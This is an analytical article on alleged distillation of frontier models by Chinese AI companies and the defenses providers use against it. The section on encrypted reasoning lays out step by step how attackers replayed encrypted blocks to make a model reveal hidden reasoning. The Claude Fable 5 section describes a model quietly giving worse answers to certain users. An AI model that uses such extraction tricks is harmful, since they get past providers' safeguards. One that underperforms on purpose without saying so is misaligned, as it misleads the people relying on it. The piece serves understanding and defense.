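| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronized accounts with shared payment methods; request data that led to specific researchers |

Anthropic also noticed that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. These are reasonable grounds, and a link to named employees would be strong evidence. But Anthropic described the evidence without publishing it, so an outsider can't judge whether a profile match meant a full name and work address or only a similar username.

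The three companies' shares are also very unequal. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that one stage of training DeepSeek's R1 used 6.4 billion tokens, and CNAS concludes that the exchanges contained orders of magnitude more, even when split three ways. An equal split would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times the R1 figure. But DeepSeek's actual share, if its exchanges were of average length, would be only 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than the R1 figure.

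In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven companies and gave much larger numbers:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
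| SenseTime, MiniMax | No figure | No period given |

Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured, with nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak. According to Anthropic, Alibaba trained three generations of its Qwen models on reasoning collected from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic says that, besides copying Claude's answers, Alibaba used Claude to help build its own systems for training models.

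SenseTime allegedly bought saved conversations from data sellers. In that case, the provider sees only the ordinary customers whose conversations somebody recorded, so it can't tell from its own logs that the answers will become training data.

Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of model substitution. Moonshot allegedly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, presented Claude's answers as those of its own Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The alleged substitute was a rival's leading model rather than a cheaper one. Some of the requests contained passwords and surveillance records that the customers had not agreed to share with an American company.

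Outsiders could have tested this claim at the time by comparing Kimi's answers with Claude's, if enough of their own requests were passed on. Now they would need saved answers from those ten days.

Anthropic described the September campaigns in more detail than the earlier ones but explained less about how it had identified the companies. It stated "high confidence" in each case. Anthropic has good reasons to withhold the logs, since publishing them would expose customers' data and help the next copier avoid detection, but it could let an independent auditor examine them and publish conclusions.

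Even complete logs would show only what the companies collected. An auditor would also need Alibaba's training data to confirm that Alibaba trained Qwen on Claude's reasoning.

### OpenAI's report and the government's advisory

OpenAI's accusation, published on September 30, concerns a much smaller operation. On July 24 and 25, the company saw about 16,000 requests from 4,000 users that fitted a pattern of attempts to extract hidden reasoning. Some of these attempts may have failed. OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users by July 28, when it stopped the operation.

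OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of this activity to people working for Moonshot but wasn't sure that all of it was connected. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that the company cited no technical evidence for the link. When asked, it declined to share more "for security reasons". Outsiders therefore have less information for judging this claim than they had for Anthropic's February account, which at least listed the kinds of evidence.

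OpenAI and Anthropic both accuse Moonshot of extracting hidden reasoning, which makes the accusation more credible. But their accounts aren't fully independent. Although the companies compete, they share information about such campaigns and would both benefit from action against Chinese rivals.

The strongest claims come from the American government. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy.

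The agencies list the American models that each company allegedly used and the skills it wanted. The agencies may well have intelligence that no company has, but outsiders can't examine it and can only compare the lists with public information such as release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek used a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the dozen include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek updated its V3 line later that year, so the agencies may have mixed up versions or dates. The error is a reason not to take every detail on trust, though it doesn't refute the accusation.

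Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published with open weights under a permissive license, so using it wouldn't normally break any rule. By listing it alongside Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China, the agencies make it harder to distinguish ordinary research from the misconduct they want to stop.

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of these companies' work. That doesn't follow, because a company could collect 151 million exchanges and still owe most of its progress to its own research.

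The accused companies' side is mostly missing from this coverage. Neither of Anthropic's reports includes a response from the companies it names. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment but had no answer by the time the article appeared. All the accusers say the copiers used resellers and large numbers of false accounts to hide their identities, and manipulated models into revealing reasoning that providers meant to keep hidden.

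### How much of a rival's ability comes from copying

On the day of Anthropic's first accusations, Lambert's newsletter Interconnects published *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, which calls the size of the benefit the core question. It also notes that prominent early research on reasoning built on Google's Gemini, so companies accused of misconduct aren't the only ones to have learned from a closed model.

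CNAS believes the benefit is large and gives several reasons. The accused companies are well funded and compete fiercely, so it would be "a remarkable strategic error" to spend so much effort on something that didn't work. A researcher at Fudan University has urged Chinese companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts". China also has fewer firms that sell expert-written training data, which suggests that its developers get such data elsewhere. Epoch AI's limited measurements of distilled models showed real improvements on particular benchmarks.

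These arguments make it likely that distillation helps, but they don't establish how much. Collecting 16 million answers would make sense even for a modest gain if it cost little compared with training a model. Developers without a local supply of expert-written data might also generate a substitute with their own models. The student models in OpenAI's experiment got most of their final score on SEC-bench Pro from practice after the distillation, at least when they had learned from summaries.

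CNAS concedes that outsiders cannot measure the effect of training on copied answers. Measuring it directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied answers and once without. Analysts don't have the model, its training data or the copied answers, and the two training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Comparing benchmark scores doesn't settle the question of distillation either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this, because programming skill may be easier to copy, but so could a decision to spend limited resources on skills customers pay for.

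How much Chinese developers gained from distillation matters for American export controls on advanced chips. If they matched American models through their own research, that would suggest the controls aren't working. Anthropic argues that much of their progress came from distillation, and that copying on this scale itself takes advanced chips, so the controls are still worthwhile. CNAS argues that distillation saves Chinese developers computing power, and also wants stricter controls. Both can be right about the chips, because using another model's answers can save computing power even though training on them takes some. But Anthropic supported the controls before it made its accusations of distillation, and its argument depends on how much distillation contributed, which nobody has measured.

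### What governments could do

CNAS proposes measures that range from legal advice to sanctions:

| Proposal | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission | Assure companies that they may share signs of copying | It would cover account and network data, not the text of requests |
| A shared industry database | Reveal campaigns spread across several providers | It works well only if all large developers and resellers join |
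| Help from the NSA | Identify who is behind anonymous accounts | The public may never see the evidence |
| Export restrictions on foreign resellers | Require a license to supply them | Under current rules, API access may not count as a controlled item |
| An executive order | Bar American companies from serving named foreign ones, and later freeze their assets | It binds only people and companies under American jurisdiction |
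| Two bills before Congress | Create a public list of offenders and extend export controls to remote access | Congress has to pass them |

One of the bills, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in April 2026. OpenAI supports tighter controls on chips and legislation that would let the government identify and punish foreign copiers. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), the bills OpenAI backs include the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act.

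Sharing information is the easiest of these measures to justify. A campaign that spreads its requests over OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon may look harmless to each company but be obvious when they combine what they see. CNAS suggests that they exchange hashes of suspicious requests, so two companies could find a match without showing each other what a customer wrote. But if one provider wrongly flagged a customer, that customer might lose access to every leading model at once, so the shared database would need a way to appeal.

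Sanctions require better evidence than logs that only the accused company's competitors have seen. CNAS argues that policymakers can't wait for complete information, which is fair for measures they can quickly reverse, but freezing a company's assets is much more serious. The government could at least have independent experts examine the logs first, and give the company a chance to respond. CNAS's plan would leave time for both, since the government would warn Chinese developers which conduct would lead to sanctions and start with the resellers.

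None of this would undo copying that has already happened. Several of the accused companies publish their models' weights. Once a model that learned from Claude is available for download, other developers can train on that model's answers without sending Anthropic a request.

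## Account checks, query limits and restricted outputs

Providers can do little about copied answers once a rival has trained on them, so they try to stop the copying as it happens. They control who may open an account, which models each account can use and how many requests it can send. They also filter individual requests, look for accounts that act together, withhold parts of replies and close accounts. Each of these controls affects honest customers too.

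### Who may open an account

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In February 2026, it said it had tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, the routes people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. Since November 20, resellers that want to connect third parties directly to OpenAI's models have needed OpenAI's approval first, 日本時事新聞 reports. The shop wouldn't need approval, because it only builds a model into its own software.

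These checks stop a rival from signing up under its own name, but the rival can go through a middleman. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those of unrelated customers. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, some resellers automatically obscure information about who sent a request. The agencies also describe Chinese companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

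Identity checks don't help against stolen API keys either, because the keys' real owners have already passed them. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026), a German article about a customer accused of copying, reports Anthropic's finding that most stolen keys on the market come from legitimate customers who accidentally left them in public code, app packages or chatbots. The provider's records then attribute the thief's requests to the customer.

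Even a check that a copier can evade may be useful in court. In LawAI's view, whether a copier used a false identity or got around access limits is a more serious legal question than whether it broke the terms of service. A provider that never asks who its customers are has less evidence that a copier used a false identity.

### Models for vetted users

Providers reserve some abilities for customers they have vetted individually. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it gave full access to the model's cybersecurity abilities to only a handful of partners, including organizations and individuals responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). In 2025, Anthropic described a similar arrangement that let some users use models without certain safety classifiers. Its staff manually checked whether each organization was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and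 kept its own systems secure.

Manually checking customers before giving them access to restricted abilities is probably the hardest control to evade with fake accounts. A proxy network can invent 20,000 customers with email addresses and payment cards, but it would struggle to get a fake power company through a manual check. However, this control protects only the abilities that the provider withholds, so a rival can still collect ordinary programming skills from the public version.

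Account checks disadvantage people who have good reasons for access but no institution behind them. An independent security researcher may be as trustworthy as a large company's staff but has less evidence to show a reviewer. Outsiders without access also can't check what the restricted version of a model can do.

### Why a limit per account is weak alone

A rate limit caps how much one account can send in a given time. Providers need these limits to stop one customer from overloading the servers. The limits would also stop someone from copying a model through a single account, but the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February spread 16 million exchanges over about 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each.

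The shop sends 10,000 complaints a day, 15 times what the average fraudulent account sent in total. One run of its regression test takes 1,000 requests. Any limit low enough to catch the average fraudulent account would therefore have blocked the shop on its first day.

The average hides some variation. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges, so each must have sent at least 3,400 on average. But a copier can respond to a lower limit by opening more accounts. At its peak, the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that volume, different limits would have these effects:

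| Daily limit per account | Accounts a copier needs for 3 million exchanges a day | Share of the shop's complaints it can process |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 10% |
| 100 | 30,000 | 1% |

The proxy network, with its 20,000 accounts, could easily have worked within a limit of 1,000, but the same limit would have left nine out of ten of the shop's complaints unsorted.

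Rate limits are more effective against attacks that need more requests. Estimating a model's hidden dimension from single log-probabilities, for example, can take about 5 billion requests. An attacker with 24,000 accounts, each limited to 1,000 requests a day, would need about 208 days, and the provider might replace the model before then.

A provider can also set limits based on what an account does. The American agencies advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for cheap subscriptions with as much traffic as a large business. 许 reports that Anthropic has tightened the limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, as long as that safeguard blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests.

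### Filters on a single request

A provider can decline a request because of its content even if the account is within its limits. OpenAI trains its models to recognize and refuse questions designed to draw out their hidden reasoning. The training examples include attacks that succeeded and ordinary requests for explanations that the model should still answer. One classifier checks the request, and another checks the output for leaked reasoning.

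The second classifier also reads what the model sends to outside tools. If the shop's agent can call a calendar tool that accepts a free-text note, an attacker could tell the model to write its reasoning in that note instead of in the visible answer.

Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier for the same purpose. It has blocked attempts to make Claude translate its earlier reasoning into another language or write it between particular tags. A two-stage design can keep false positives low without running the slower check on every request. If a quick first stage wrongly flagged 2% of honest requests, and a slower second stage cleared 96% of those, 0.08% of honest requests would be blocked.

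To detect misuse such as hacking, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's internal activations, as well as checks that run after the reply is sent. Those later checks can't withdraw the reply, but they can lead the company to close the account.

Any of these filters could miss an ordinary-looking request. In an example from Anthropic, copiers used a prompt that asks for data analysis "grounded in real data" with complete reasoning. A business analyst might write the same thing. Blocking such prompts would annoy many customers, and the copier would only have to reword the request.

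### Accounts that act together

A prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic therefore looks for accounts that share payment methods, internet addresses or timing. It noticed DeepSeek's alleged campaign partly because the accounts sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, as if a program were dividing the work between them.

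If 500 accounts send 600 requests each, no single account stands out. But if they share three payment cards and use the same prompt template, the provider can treat them as one customer that has sent 300,000 requests. This removes much of the advantage of spreading requests across accounts. Someone trying to copy the model can respond by using more cards, varying the wording and sending requests at irregular times, but all of this takes extra money or effort.

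Linking accounts can harm honest customers. A university's students may look like a single network to the provider because they share an internet address, use the same course template and all start work an hour before a deadline. Customers of one reseller may look like one too. If the provider closes a whole group of accounts because some of them were copying, the honest customers in that group also lose access.

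### Reasoning that can't leave its conversation

Some controls apply to all users, whether or not the provider suspects them. Most providers have stopped returning the log-probabilities that outsiders could once use to work out part of a model. The leading developers return hidden reasoning only in summarized or encrypted form.

Encryption alone wasn't enough, because the provider's own server decrypts the reasoning when a conversation continues. The attack went roughly like this:

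1. The attacker asks a hard question and receives an answer along with an encrypted block of reasoning.
2. The attacker puts the block into a different conversation, or rewrites the messages that came before it.
3. The server decrypts the block and gives it to the model as part of the new prompt.
4. The attacker's new instructions ask the model to write out what it has just read.

This method doesn't require the attacker to break the encryption. OpenAI says the campaign it made public on September 30 used it. The activity began on July 1, more than three weeks before its peak.

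For GPT-6.2, OpenAI ties each block of reasoning to the conversation that produced it and drops the block if someone changes an earlier message. Anthropic's version, which it calls preserved thinking, checks whether the system prompt, tools or earlier messages have changed. If so, the customer gets an error, unless they have chosen to continue without the affected reasoning. Both companies also stop older models with weaker safeguards from reading the reasoning of newer ones.

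Anthropic applied this rule to new accounts first, because it saw the most copying there. For Claude Opus 5.5, for example, the rule covers only accounts created since August 31, 2026, so a copier could avoid it by using an older account. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it covers every account.

Anthropic also restricts the use of each block of reasoning on several of its newest models to the account that created it and any linked accounts. Without this restriction, a copier who lost an account could continue the extraction from another, using saved encrypted conversations. The restriction also protects customers who share a transcript without knowing what private information the encrypted part contains.

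### How much a ban costs the copier

As a last resort, providers close the account. Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after their attacks began. OpenAI closes between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week, and says the number rose sharply in the summer of 2026.

In two hours, a program that sent one request every 10 seconds would still reach the February average of 670 exchanges before the ban. If a replacement account cost $5, it would add 0.7 cents to the cost of each exchange. If the provider closed the account after 67 exchanges, it would add 7 cents, which could be more than the exchange itself costs. A ban therefore raises the cost per exchange most when it comes early, but that is also when the provider has the least evidence for it.

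Anthropic says its defenses have cost it "meaningful revenue" because it turned away paying customers who wanted trillions of tokens. At Claude Fable 5's undiscounted prices, each trillion tokens would bring in $10 million as input or $50 million as output, though the customers copying its models may have used cheaper ones. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals, but it would earn more in the short run by selling to them.

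### What the companies' figures measure

In October, Anthropic reported that its new methods had reduced the data that distillers collected by about 90 to 99 percent, and called the evidence early. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, makes clear that this refers to reasoning tokens. OpenAI published results from an internal test in November. The figures aren't comparable:

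| Figure | What the company measured | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 90–99% less | Reasoning that distillers extracted through Anthropic's own platform | Extraction that Anthropic didn't notice, and the use of ordinary answers |
| Anthropic: under 0.1% | Legitimate requests that the classifier wrongly blocked | Which customers and tasks they came from |
| OpenAI: 54.0% to 0.2% | Average success of attacks on the reasoning behind earlier questions | How much of the fall came from the new model and how much from the new safeguards |
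| OpenAI: 22.9% to 0.9% | Average success of attacks on the reasoning behind the current question | The same |

Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Suppose distillers used to collect 100 million reasoning tokens in ways it could detect and 10 million in ways it couldn't. If the new defenses cut the first number to 1 million and left the second unchanged, Anthropic would measure a fall of 99%, but the total would have fallen by 90%, from 110 million to 11 million. That would still be a large improvement, but most of the remaining extraction would be undetected.

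OpenAI's figures don't have this problem because they come from a controlled test. Six AI models played the attacker, adapted to the target's replies, and saw only what an outside customer could see. But the earlier results are for GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and the later ones are for GPT-6.2 Astra with new safeguards. Testing GPT-6 Astra with the new safeguards would separate their effect from that of the model change. OpenAI could do this, since it has started to apply some of the improvements to the older model.

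An attacker will also choose whichever method works best. At first, the best method was to target the reasoning behind earlier questions, which succeeded 54.0% of the time. Now it is to target the current question, which succeeds 0.9% of the time. For an attacker who switches methods, the success rate has therefore fallen by a factor of 60, rather than the factor of 270 calculated from the first pair of numbers.

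Suppose a copier wants 28,000 reasoning traces and the success rates apply to single requests. The copier would need about 52,000 attempts at a 54.0% success rate and 3.1 million at 0.9%. If each attempt cost two cents, the bill would rise from about $1,000 to $62,000, which a large company could easily pay. Making 3.1 million suspicious requests without losing its accounts would be harder. Filters and bans therefore work much better together than either would alone.

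OpenAI didn't publish a false positive rate, so outsiders can't tell how often the improved filter blocks customers' legitimate requests. That rate matters because a filter that refused every request would also reduce the success of attacks to zero.

These results also concern only hidden reasoning. In Anthropic's own experiment, a student model trained on summaries still reached most of the score of one trained on full traces, so even hiding the traces perfectly wouldn't stop distillation.

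### Answers that teach a copier less

A provider could also return an answer that is still useful to read but bad to train on. Researchers proposed one way to do this, antidistillation sampling, in 2025. The provider keeps a small model as a stand-in for the copier's student, and a second version of it with slightly altered weights that make it worse at its tasks. At each step, the provider checks which tokens the worse version finds more likely than the original does. Training on those tokens would tend to push a student in the wrong direction, so the provider raises their chances:

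*p*ᵢ ∝ exp(*z*ᵢ/τ + *λ*Δᵢ)

Here Δᵢ is the estimated harm to a student from token *i*, and *λ* is the strength of the defense. In the parcel example, suppose Δ is −1 for Monday, 1 for Tuesday and 0 for Friday:

| Strength *λ* | Monday | Tuesday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.25 | 56.2% | 34.1% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 45.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9.0% |

If the parcel really comes on Monday, customers get the right answer less often because of the defense. At full strength, the defense makes the wrong day the most likely answer in this example. The damage may be smaller in a long piece of reasoning, where the model can recover from an odd word, but the provider still has to weigh answer quality against the harm to someone copying the model.

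Trace rewriting, a method from 2026, avoids part of this drawback. After the model finishes its reasoning and answer as usual, another model rewrites the reasoning to make it harder to learn from and leaves the answer unchanged. The rewriting takes extra computation, and the customer gets reasoning that no longer records how the model reached its answer. An engineer trying to find out why an agent made a mistake could be worse off with a misleading trace than with no trace.

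The two methods may not work for long, since Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning after distillation easily breaks such defenses. The methods are also most useful to providers that show their models' reasoning, and the leading developers of closed models have stopped doing so.

The American agencies nonetheless recommended in September that companies "subtly alter" their responses to suspected copiers, to make copying less worthwhile. Most customers would be unaffected, since the provider would alter only the responses to those it suspects. But the same agencies report that copiers use sophisticated systems to check the quality of what they collect and detect countermeasures. Copiers who detect altered answers can discard them. A wrongly suspected customer probably has no such system, and may act on an answer that the provider has deliberately made worse.

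### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had tried something similar three months earlier, for a different purpose. The documentation for Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, described a safeguard against using the model to develop advanced AI, for example to build systems for training large models. Unlike Anthropic's safeguards against distillation, hacking and biological misuse, this one was not visible to the user.

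The model would still answer, but less well. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the three methods Anthropic listed. Anthropic could change the prompt, add numbers to the model's internal values to steer its behavior, or use a version with a small addition to its weights. A customer would see the same model name in each case.

Fortune reported that Anthropic estimated the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic argued that using the limit to enforce its ban on building competing models would avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms. Ready, who runs a small travel app with its own ranking model, objected that ordinary companies now train models too. When Claude gave bad advice on training a model, a developer couldn't tell whether Claude had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden rule had taken effect.

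Even a share as small as 0.03% of all traffic could include most of the traffic from a company that trains models. Such customers would have had the most trouble, and they could not have known that their traffic was in the 0.03%.

Interconnects, which accepted the visible filters, called this the damaging part of the story. Within two days, Anthropic told WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff", apologized, and promised to make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the reversal but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

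Providers have a real security reason for secrecy. An attacker who sees a refusal learns at once that a certain wording doesn't work, and can try others until one does. If the provider quietly returns worse answers instead, the attacker may spend weeks and a lot of money collecting useless data.

A provider can tell a customer that it has declined or changed a request without revealing which signals triggered the decision, just as a bank that blocks a payment tells the customer that the payment hasn't gone through. An attacker learns something from this notice, though less than from an explanation, and tighter limits on repeated attempts make it harder to learn more.

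The more customers a provider wrongly suspects, the stronger the case for disclosing when it weakens answers. A customer who gets a refusal can rephrase the request, complain or use another model, but one who gets a weakened answer sees nothing wrong and so doesn't know to do any of these. An auditor in this position might publish the result as the model's normal performance, and a customer testing for a substituted model might accuse an innocent reseller. Silent changes could be justified when the provider has strong evidence that an account is involved in fraud, but it could also close the account.

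### What false alarms cost honest customers

Anthropic says its classifier has a false positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, it would wrongly block fewer than 10,000 of 10 million legitimate requests. If the traffic also included 10,000 real extraction attempts and the classifier caught them all, up to half of the blocked requests would still be legitimate.

Anthropic charges for these blocks, but the amounts are small for most people. At $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 blocked requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost their senders $100 in total. The interruption matters more, especially for agents. If an agent makes 200 requests to finish a task and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, at least one request will be wrongly blocked in about 18% of tasks. An agent that can't handle the refusal may then stop partway through a task, such as issuing a refund.

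False alarms also affect some users more than others. A business that uses a model to sort complaints will rarely trigger a filter for extracted reasoning, while a developer who keeps asking a model to explain its decisions may do so every day. A user quoted by KIberblick reported that an agent doing harmless work on tax forms had triggered a warning about "reasoning extraction". The average false alarm rate across all traffic is a poor guide to the rate for the users most affected.

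The rules on preserved reasoning affect more people, because many programs edit a conversation while it is running. They shorten old tool results to save tokens, replace early messages with a summary, insert reminders or change the available tools. On the affected models, any of these edits can now cause an error or make the model lose its earlier reasoning. If the model has to redo 4,000 tokens of reasoning at $50 per million, the customer pays another 20 cents and waits longer, and the answer may be worse.

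Each company offers a replacement tool that shortens long conversations without losing all the reasoning, and Anthropic is testing a way to change tools partway through a conversation. Leaving the history unchanged lets the provider reuse cached work more often, which lowers the customer's costs. But customers have to rewrite software that used to work and become more dependent on one provider's tools. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, don't have to change anything, so the rule gives it a small advantage over rival agents built on the same API.

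### How to prove that you aren't copying

On November 24, an anonymous user of the forum Hacker News asked how a company could prove that it wasn't distilling Claude. According to the post, Anthropic had accused the company of collecting Claude's answers to train its own model and given it 24 hours to show otherwise. The company said it didn't train models. It suspected that its automated regression tests, which ran whenever it changed its AI settings, had led to the accusation.

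Nobody has verified this. The user didn't publish Anthropic's message or say anything further in the discussion, and Anthropic hadn't commented publicly by November 26. Several readers thought a thief might have used the company's key, which would fit Anthropic's description of the trade in stolen keys. Under Anthropic's terms, the customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account.

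The explanation is still plausible. The shop's regression test also sends the same complaints repeatedly and saves every answer, much as a copier would to collect examples of how Claude sorts complaints. The two differ in what they do with the answers later, which the provider can't see.

The shop can't prove that it never trained a model on the answers, but it can make the innocent explanation easy to check. KIberblick recommends using separate keys for tests and daily operations, recording which program sent which requests, and keeping the history of the test code. With separate keys, the shop can turn off one that shows unusual activity without stopping its business. KIberblick also recommends trying out a second provider in advance. Moving everything to OpenAI wouldn't remove the problem, since OpenAI also forbids customers to use its output to build competing models.

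A 24-hour deadline, if the report is true, would be far too short for a small company whose only engineer might be on holiday. The provider could first slow down a suspicious account, explain in general terms what looked wrong, and have a person consider the customer's explanation. An immediate ban makes more sense for an account that uses stolen payment cards.

These restrictions hinder outside auditors more than the shop, because auditors' work looks even more like copying. They may send about a thousand requests for a single 32-word snippet to find out whether a model was trained on a text. To detect a substituted model, they send the same prompts repeatedly and compare the answers. To test whether a summary matches the model's reasoning, they may have to ask for that reasoning in several ways, which the filters are meant to detect.

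Auditors usually guard against special treatment by buying access through ordinary accounts that the provider doesn't recognize. If they spread their tests over several accounts, those accounts will share a purpose, a template and perhaps a payment card, like the accounts of a small proxy network. Registering the accounts with the provider would prevent a ban, but it would also tell the provider which requests are tests. An independent body could keep the list instead and reveal an account's purpose only after the provider had flagged it. The provider would then have to trust that body not to vouch for someone copying its model.
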